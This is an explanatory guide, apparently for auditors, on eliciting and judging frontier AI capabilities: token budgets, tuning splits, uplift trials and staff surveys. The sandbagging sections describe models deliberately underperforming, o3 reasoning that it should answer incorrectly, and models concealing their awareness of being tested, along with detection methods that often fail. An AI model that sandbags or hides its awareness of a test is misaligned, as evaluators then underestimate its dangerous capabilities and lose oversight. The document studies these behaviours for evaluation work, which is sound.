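UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to improve a model's performance without training it further. Testers can write prompts that encourage it to plan or split up the task, give it a command line or internet access, or build a harness that makes it revise its work. They can also have it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. According to UK AISI, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. An auditor who skips them may underestimate what attackers will be able to do with the model.

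Removing refusals can matter just as much. On two of SecureBio's biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than the new model SecureBio was testing. Scoring only the answered questions is a partial fix, because the refused ones may have been harder. Testing a version of the model that refuses less gives better evidence, and UK AISI received one for its cyber tests of GPT-5.5.

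Repeated attempts also raise scores. Testers often report "pass@k", which UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks the model solves at least once in *k* separate runs. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt and 90.5% with five, according to OpenAI's release document. The margins of error were 16 and 13 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

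Fine-tuning is usually the most powerful method, but it changes the model. Training on a handful of examples mostly brings out skills the model already has, while training on thousands can teach it new ones. So the more data the auditor uses, the weaker the score is as evidence of what the released model can do.

### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

An auditor who tries many prompts and settings will find some that score well by luck. Suppose the model averages 40% with each of 20 prompts, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs. If the auditor runs each prompt once, the best score will typically be about 49%, and reporting it would overstate the model's ability by nine points. A prompt can also suit the quirks of particular tasks, for example by mentioning a tool that few other tasks need.

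To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- The exploratory set has two to five tasks. The auditor uses them to experiment by hand and see how the model behaves.
- The tuning set typically has 70% to 80% of the tasks. The auditor uses it to compare prompts, tools and settings.
- The final set has the other 20% to 30%. The auditor doesn't look at these tasks until the setup is fixed, and reports only the score on this set.

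The Network describes tuning and scoring on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

These proportions work badly for a small suite. If the final set has 25 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is too wide to compare the score with most thresholds. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more than its share of the suite. With a small suite, the auditor can tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep the whole suite for the final score.

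Some failures on the final tasks are still worth fixing. METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, from real ones. Testers may fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. They make a good-faith effort to reduce real failures on the tuning tasks, then accept any that remain in the final test. The auditor should define "spurious" before seeing the final results, because almost any failure can look spurious to someone who wants a higher score.

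### Scores that keep rising with the budget

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in a series of steps. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The models would probably do better with even more tokens, so the score at the largest budget is a lower bound on what they can do.

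Long tasks need large token budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that agents needed for software and cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would take. Very roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a dangerous capability. One of UK AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the leading models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

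Newer models gain more from a large token budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in tests with the security company Irregular, larger budgets substantially improved the scores of both older and newer models, but models from November 2025 gained more than earlier ones. An auditor who reuses last year's token limit may therefore underestimate how much better a new model is than the old one. The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

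McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern holds outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tasks from five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. When a run grew long, the model replaced its earlier work with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and was told whether each one was right in half the runs and only that it had been saved in the other half.

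Larger token budgets substantially improved scores on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields), though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and help little when feedback is weak.

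The rules for submitting answers also affected the results. Telling the models whether they were right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test. Whether an auditor should allow such feedback depends on the claim being tested. A hacker can see whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is realistic in a cyber test. A novice following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not find out that a step failed until much later, if at all.

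McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several short runs that used the same total number of tokens. Short runs worked best on plain questions and worst on tasks where the agent's changes to its environment carry over from one step to the next. An auditor testing an agent should therefore try longer runs as well as more runs.

A score can stop rising before the model reaches its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on steps, a timeout or poor handling of long sessions can cause such a plateau. The auditor can check the logs to see why each run ended, then remove any such restriction and test again.

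A longer budget can even lower a score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimate redshift, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. The researchers scored the estimates with R², where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than guessing the average every time. When agents had no extra information about the task, a longer budget lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. When they had enough information to use the time well, the longer budget raised the average from −0.61 to −0.38. The auditor should therefore vary the budget and the rest of the setup together, since testing each separately could miss the best combination.

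### Extrapolating beyond the largest budget

In UK AISI's March tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If $x$ is the budget, the score is

$$s(x) = a + b\log_{10} x.$$

METR (2026) describes another common pattern, the power law $s(x) = c\,x^k$, in which each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. This curve can be hard to distinguish from the logarithmic one using only a few runs with small token budgets. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 10 million. The logarithmic curve predicts 50% at 100 million, and the power law predicts 61%. If the model has already reached a plateau, the score will stay at 35%. With a threshold of 50%, the verdict would depend on which curve the auditor chose.

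The auditor can test an extrapolation by fitting the curve to scores at the smaller budgets and checking whether it predicts the score at the largest budget they can run. They should report the prediction as a range and keep it separate from the measured score. They should also check that the runs are comparable. METR notes that an agent told it has a week may choose a different strategy from one told it has a day. The first day of a week-long run may therefore not show what the agent would do with a one-day limit.

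Predicting a plateau is risky too. Becker recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators using METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, were sure the models' scores would soon level off with more computing power, but when they collected more data, the scores kept rising. That is one benchmark, and UK AISI notes that other METR results suggest the scaling may not hold for all software tasks. METR also says that some tasks may follow no consistent curve.

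### When to stop

The auditor has to decide how many times to repeat each test and how large a budget to give each attempt. UK AISI's optstop tool, which the previous section described, helps with the number of repeats. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in trials. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the auditor is looking for. More repeats make the score more precise, but if each attempt has a small budget, the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

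To set the budget for an attempt, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, so a success costs $200 on average. If a larger budget raises the cost of an attempt to $8 and the success rate to 10%, a success costs $80. If a still larger budget raises them to $20 and 15%, a success costs $133. UK AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest, because beyond it much of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong.

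That is a sensible place to stop when the question is what most users would pay for. But it can be too early to conclude that a model can't do something, because the success rate in this example is still rising. An attacker who badly wants one success might pay $133. About 8% of UK AISI's cyber tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an auditor who stopped at the cheapest point could have missed them. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

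The auditor can also stop when the score crosses the threshold, because more elicitation won't restore the claim, or after spending more than the attackers named in the claim could afford. If the money runs out before either happens, the auditor reports the curve and states that it was still rising.

### When elicitation overstates ability

Extreme elicitation can produce scores that no real user would achieve. METR quotes a study by Kapoor and colleagues about AlphaCode, an early programming model. AlphaCode solved almost none of its tasks on the first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Few people would pay for a million tries, and those who did would also need a way to recognise the right answer. METR also cites a study by Brown and colleagues, which found that common methods of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples when there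 is no automatic checker. Pass@k therefore overstates what a user gets unless the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

OpenAI's playbook similarly warns that too large a budget when testing safeguards can make an attack seem more likely or more severe than it is. Testers may also run a model under conditions that customers don't get. For example, UK AISI switched off the developers' filters in its cyber tests, and it acknowledges that the public can't buy models in that configuration.

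But a token budget that seems extreme may not cost much. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt, a model with a 5% success rate produces a success for about $200. Token prices also tend to fall, so a criminal gang may be able to afford a token budget later in the model's life that only a government would pay for this year.

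In its protocol, UK AISI suggests matching the elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of attacker. An auditor could report one score for an ordinary customer using the public product, another for a skilled criminal with $1,000 to spend per target, and a third for a well-funded team with the safeguards removed. The auditor could then accept a developer's claim about novices even while rejecting its claim about experts. If the developer doesn't specify which attackers its claim covers, the auditor should assume the strongest attacker who could plausibly get the model, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating one.

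### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

All these methods assume that the model is performing as well as it can. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The goals in the system prompt strongly affected how deceptive the model was, so these results don't show how often it would deliberately underperform in an ordinary test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score in physics would bring a penalty: "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly.

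A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell which tasks are tests, or which results its developer will act on. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so evaluation awareness doesn't prove sandbagging.

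Sandbagging is a gap between what a model did and what it could have done, and it is hard to detect because an auditor testing a new model knows only what the model did. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore tests whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents describing a world in which high scores on a certain test led to retraining that weakened the model, then gave the models that test. The system prompt also told the models to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, so a low score is better evidence that a model will follow that instruction than that it would hide an ability unprompted.

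On multiple-choice tests, an auditor can look for scores well below what guessing would produce. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about one in a thousand, so such a score suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this idea to detect patients who fake memory problems. It has worked less well on AI so far. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour one position in the list of answers instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffled the answers to expose this pattern, but warns that the check might not work on a more sophisticated model.

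### Changing the incentives

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model the same kind of questions under two conditions. In the first, the model learns that a high score could lead its developer to remove the ability or cancel the release. In the second, it has no such reason to fail. If it does much worse in the first condition, it is probably sandbagging.

Apollo ran these tests on a near-final version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the results in its release document. The model answered every question correctly in two of the tests, with or without the incentive. In a third test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

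The reasoning traces make this less reassuring. In the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive, and none without it, showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). In some traces, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". The incentive probably revealed that this was a test, so the model may have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

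The other 48% of the samples, in which the model showed no clear suspicion that it was being tested, are better evidence. Even if every wrong answer came from these samples, the model would have answered more than 99% of them correctly. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't readily sandbag under this kind of pressure, but much weaker evidence that it never would.

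A growing problem is that models can be aware they are being tested without writing it in their reasoning. Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate awareness of being tested in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. The rate fell for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that the lower rate "could mean that this awareness is less visible to evaluators". At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to keep its awareness internal. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because a model can think about how its work will be graded without suspecting that it is being tested.

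METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its test environment. It warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An auditor should therefore treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as weak evidence. That evidence is stronger if the developer hasn't trained the model on how its reasoning looks, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

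### A contest between sandbaggers and auditors

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured how well the available detection methods work together. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other three had no hidden ability, but some behaved oddly in ways that could look suspicious. A second team, working blind, tried to identify the sandbagging models.

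In the first round, the auditing team had 160 person-hours and could read logs, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, wrongly accused all three normal models of sandbagging, and said it was confident that the other sandbagger was the only model fit for release. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. The rules required 90% confidence for an accusation to count, which probably made the team sound surer than it was.

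Taylor and colleagues analysed the methods in more detail afterwards, when they knew the answers:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | People and AI models look for implausible mistakes | Found nothing suspicious in one sandbagger and raised many false alarms about normal models |
| Changing the prompt | A large jump in the score may reveal hidden ability | Raised some normal models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' |
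| Probes | A simple classifier looks for signs of deception in the model's activations | Gave strong signals on one sandbagger and failed on the other, with some false alarms |
| Adding noise to the weights | Small random changes may disrupt the sandbagging more than the skill | Best scores rose by about 9% on tasks with sandbagging and 4% on others |
| Fine-tuning on the same test | The model trains on one correct worked example | Fully restored both sandbaggers' performance, but also improved some normal models |
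| Fine-tuning on other tests | As above, with an example from a different test | Worked on the model that sandbagged broadly, but not on the one that did so only in hacking tasks |
| Training the model not to refuse | The model learns to comply with harmful requests | Didn't improve any model |

The results for adding noise show why a method needs a realistic trial. Noise roughly doubled the performance of models that had simply been told to underperform, but in the models from the contest, the difference between tasks with and without sandbagging was too small and inconsistent to be useful.

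Fine-tuning worked best, and the team might have caught both sandbaggers with more time. It never trained the second sandbagger on a hacking task, the only kind of task on which that model underperformed. It trained the model on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking and wrongly became less suspicious. Later analysis showed that one worked hacking example would have raised the model's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

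But the sandbagger had hidden only 13 points, so fine-tuning did more than undo the sandbagging. One normal model gained 10 points on a science test after the same fine-tuning. In tic-tac-toe, the models' scores usually rose to almost 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the example. A large gain after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, or show how much ability it had hidden.

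The contest had a single auditing team, and both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, so its results don't give reliable detection rates. The sandbaggers had learned a fixed rule about when to underperform. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to underperform, or harder, because it might better resist fine-tuning. In an easier practice game, the auditing team caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations.

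### What later research adds

Work since the contest has not produced a dependable detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes perform differently from model to model and struggle to detect kinds of deception they weren't trained on. An auditor who uses a probe should first validate it on the model under audit, such as by telling the model to underperform and checking that the probe responds. Taylor and colleagues' auditing team did this and as a result correctly discarded the probes that didn't work on the second sandbagger.

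Fine-tuning remains the most promising way to recover hidden ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the weights can already draw out hidden capability by training on correct examples. But *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes training that seemed to stop sandbagging in models whose system prompts told them to sandbag. The training had in fact made them worse at following their system prompts in general, so it might do nothing for a model that sandbags without instructions.

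Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging through fine-tuning, because removing it is easier than detecting it. This suits a capability audit, which has to establish what a model can do, not why it did badly earlier. If fine-tuning on a few correct examples raises the score from 30% to 55%, the claim that the model's capability is below 50% becomes doubtful, whether or not the model was sandbagging. The auditor still has to rule out the possibility that the fine-tuning taught the model the skill, for example by giving the same training to an older model that has no known reason to sandbag.

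This approach needs correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Examples from another model can also disrupt how a reasoning model works and lower its score. The EU's Code of Practice requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, as well as safety margins for uncertainty about the risk (Apollo Research, 2026). An auditor who can't fine-tune the model has more reason to insist on a wide margin between the score and the threshold.

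### Model M with a better setup

In the invented example, the auditor tunes the setup on 30 cyber-attack tasks from another suite, so that all 94 solvable tasks remain available for the final score. The auditor uses three of the 30 for exploration and 27 for tuning, then installs two missing tools, clarifies the instructions and adds a feature that summarises earlier work in long sessions. On the 27 tuning tasks, the helpful-only version of Model M improves from 9 successes to 13.

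The auditor then fixes the setup, hides the secret text properly in the three shortcut tasks, and gives the helpful-only version one attempt at each of the 94 tasks with ten times the developer's token limit. This version solves 43 (45.7%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 56%. Six of the 43 successes come in the second half of the new token limit, so the score is still rising when the runs end. These longer runs leave the auditor no time for the other nine attempts the agreed claim allows. More attempts could only add solved tasks, so 43 is also a lower bound on what Model M would solve with ten attempts at each task.

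To look for sandbagging in Model M, the invented model, the auditor gives it the 27 tuning tasks twice more, once with a note that a high score will delay its release and once with a note that a low score will. It solves 12 tasks with the first note and 13 with the second. Model M never mentions underperforming on purpose in its reasoning traces, but in 11 of the runs with the first note, it writes that it may be in a test. The auditor has no stronger check because the developer refused to allow fine-tuning.

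## Weighing surveys, human trials and expert judgement

Automated tests can't settle some claims, even with a better harness or a larger budget. One reason is saturation, where models score too high for a test to reveal their limits. Anthropic used to rely on a suite of research tasks to show that its models lacked the skills to speed up AI research. In April 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model had exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on every task, so the suite could no longer show that the model lacked those skills.

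Other claims are about what people achieve with a model. Whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help depends on the novice's manual skill as well as the model's answers, so the model's test score is only indirect evidence.

Besides test scores, developers use staff surveys, trials with human participants, specialists' opinions, open-ended tasks and records of use. This evidence often bears more directly on a claim about a model's capabilities than a test score does, but it is easier to bias, even by accident.

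### Staff surveys

In a staff survey, employees report what a model can do after using it in their own work. Surveys are inexpensive, and the respondents have seen the model handle messy assignments that no test includes. The best-documented example is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was neither at nor very close to the point of fully automating research in key fields.

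Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to the claim that Opus 4.6 was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on its harness and tools.

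Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. They said that the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The range may be so wide because they did very different work, or because they were guessing. Some had used earlier snapshots of the model instead of the final one.

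### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 claim

METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. Its most serious criticism of the survey concerned the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

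The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described it to staff as a main input to deciding whether a stricter safety level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these minor problems, but both could have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 had chosen a higher probability at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate but not raise it. Someone who had chosen the lowest option might also have misread the question,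 and Anthropic would not have found out.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR reported more accurately that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

The small sample was another weakness. Colleagues also hear the same stories about a model, so 16 answers may contain much less information than 16 independent ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's answers, a survey of $n$ people is worth about as much as one with

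$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 people count as about three.

Even a large, neutral survey can mislead if respondents misjudge AI's effects. METR doubted such judgements because of its own experiments. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate what it might do with better tools.

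METR also criticised the reasoning from the survey to the conclusion. It argued that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. It also said Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing that dangerous automation would appear there first.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field of science. METR also found Anthropic's examples of the model's mistakes and its analysis of how staff used the model helpful but not sufficient.

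The review has two versions because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's harness. METR recommends reading the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The expected corrections would make the report's description of the survey accurate, but they wouldn't fix the answer options or the small sample, so METR concludes in both versions that the published evidence was inadequate.

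Anthropic's next survey, on Mythos Preview, had 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three more months of work on its harness. This time Anthropic published the answers without follow-up conversations, although it suspected they would have lowered the numbers. It still called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement. A reader can't tell how many respondents would have had to disagree before Anthropic called the results inconsistent with that conclusion.

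An auditor who receives a survey should ask for the questionnaire, everyone's first answers and a list of the people who didn't respond. They can also test the judgement of the staff who responded by asking them to predict whether the model will succeed at 20 specific tasks, then running those tasks. If the staff predict badly, their opinion about the next three months deserves little weight.

### Uplift trials

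An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance. In the strongest design, researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with only ordinary resources such as web searches. Any difference in skill between the groups is then due to chance, and the researchers can calculate how large it is likely to be.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 77 novices with access to language models and 76 with only the internet attempted tasks that model a reverse genetics workflow (making a virus from its genetic code). The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing a sequence of three tasks. About 5.2% of the group with language models completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

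That looks like reassuring evidence of no uplift, but only nine people succeeded in total. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better, so the trial can't exclude the possibility that the models nearly doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about

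$$n = \frac{2.8^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 320$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. Exploratory analyses also suggested that the models helped novices start tasks and get further through them.

A second study found a large effect on work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a scientific or technical background for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with such a background and programming experience for longer coding tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The groups were small, and the 10 each completed several tasks over two months, so there is less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests.

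These results are compatible, because a novice can copy a model's correct answer into a form but can't learn to keep cells free of contamination that way. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The computer study is more relevant to claims about planning an attack, and the laboratory trial is more relevant to claims about making a pathogen, though the trial's main result is too imprecise to establish that the models didn't help.

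An auditor should check whether members of the control group secretly used AI, which would hide an effect, and whether people who dropped out are still in the analysis. Refusals or poor prompting may also have lowered the results, and the laboratory study suggests that future trials could train participants more often and more thoroughly. Trials take so long that the models they test are often out of date by the time results appear. Stronger models were available when the laboratory results appeared in February 2026, so a finding of little uplift from the mid-2025 models can't by itself show that a newer model gives little uplift.

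### Specialists' judgement

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model about a dangerous task in their field and judge how much the model would help with it. They can spot a mistake that a grader would miss but that would ruin an experiment. Biologists doing this work gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 out of 4.

Experts are a poor substitute for novices because they may fill in a missing step without noticing, which makes the model look more useful than it is, or dismiss basic advice that a beginner would badly need. Their ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. An auditor can mix the model's answers with some from an older model and some from human specialists, remove the labels, and have at least two experts rate each answer before they talk to each other. If the experts can't recognise the human specialists' work as better, any low ratings they give the model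 are weak evidence that its answers are poor.

Sometimes the expert is a company official. Anthropic says it concluded that Mythos Preview fell below the automated research threshold mainly because of its day-to-day experience of using the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the qualitative judgement that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic considers the judgement informed, but concedes that its basis is hard to make clear to outsiders.

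An auditor can't rerun an official's judgement, but can interview some of the people who informed it, including ones the official didn't choose. The auditor can also ask the official to write down what the next model will and won't be able to do, then compare those predictions with what happens. A record of accurate predictions would be a better reason to trust the official's judgement than seniority is.

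### Open-ended tasks from real work

Open-ended tasks resemble the work a model would do outside a test, where there may be no single right answer. In one such task, Mythos Preview had to study a small set of measurements and design RNA sequences that would perform a function well. Anthropic compared eight attempts by the model with work by people from the US machine learning and biology job market. The people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use. On average, the model did better than three-quarters of the people but worse than the best one.

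This is a good comparison because the sequences were unpublished and the company Dyno graded the model and the people by the same rubric. It still covers only a few hours' work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the implications for longer projects are unclear.

Anthropic also published examples of Mythos Preview failing at real work. In one, a user twice asked the model to fact-check a tutorial it had written and still found errors. In another, the model had finished speeding up some code but then ran about 160 more experiments, which it described in its notes as "Pure grind", mostly rerunning the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

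Such failures show how the model goes wrong but not how often, because Anthropic didn't sample them at random. It searched internal reports of problems, with Claude's help, and picked failures it considered representative and easy to share. As with logs, estimating a rate requires a random sample, here of real assignments. Ideally, people would do the same assignments for comparison.

### Records of actual use

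Records of use show what people did with a model, which can differ from what they remember. They can also cover a wider range of work than a survey of 16 colleagues could. For example, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

People choose which jobs to give a model. If they delegate only what they expect it to handle, the success rate will look high, and records of that work won't show whether it could do the rest. Activity is also easier to count than value. The State of AI reports that by the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a staff survey, Anthropic employees estimated their own gain at 50%. An auditor has to ask which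 of these measures, if either, reflects the pace of research.

The absence of reports can also be evidence, as it was for METR. Its strength depends on how likely a report would be if the model had the ability. Suppose that if a model could automate a scientific field, there would be an 80% chance of a credible report within a few months, and that there is no chance of a false report. If no report appears in that time, the odds that the model can do it fall to a fifth of what they were. The absence of reports is only weak evidence that a model can't help build weapons, because anyone using it for that would try to keep it secret.

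### The August 2026 Risk Report

By August, Anthropic was less sure about automated research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. But February's overall rating had been "very low", so the official estimate had risen too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress is one of Anthropic's thresholds, which partly answers METR's objection that full automation is not the only danger.

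Anthropic had also added CoBench, a test that measures how often a model can diagnose the cause of real work problems that the company's staff have already solved (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

CoBench is stronger evidence than a survey, but the gap between Model 2's 62.8% and the 85% threshold is hard to interpret. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, so Model 2 could probably diagnose more than 62.8% of the full set. The 85% threshold is a judgement, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. An auditor could test this threshold by having some of Anthropic's researchers attempt problems that their colleagues solved.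 If they scored 70%, the threshold would be too high.

Anthropic used interviews for fields other than AI. One person estimated that AI had accelerated robotics research by 10%, while estimates for biotechnology were that physical bottlenecks still kept the effect small. These interviews begin to provide the evidence about other fields that METR had asked for, but a single interview can't support a precise figure for robotics. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

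### Combining unlike evidence

A survey result and a trial result have no common unit, so averaging them makes little sense. The auditor can instead ask how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the auditor multiplies the ratios:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_k.$$

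Suppose the odds that a model can't automate research start at even. A survey, an official's judgement and a list of failures are each three times as likely if it can't as if it can. If the three were independent, together they would raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if they all reflect the same office conversations, the second and third add almost nothing, and the odds are close to 3 to 1, or 75%.

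The evidence on Mythos Preview all depended on employees, who answered the survey, informed the official's judgement through their conversations, and supplied the failures through their complaints. If they had all used the model with the same poor tools, every source would have understated its ability. METR's tests of Opus 4.6 added more evidence because different people ran them on different tasks. Even so, outside tests and internal impressions could both be wrong if the model was sandbagging, or if nobody had yet built a good enough harness.

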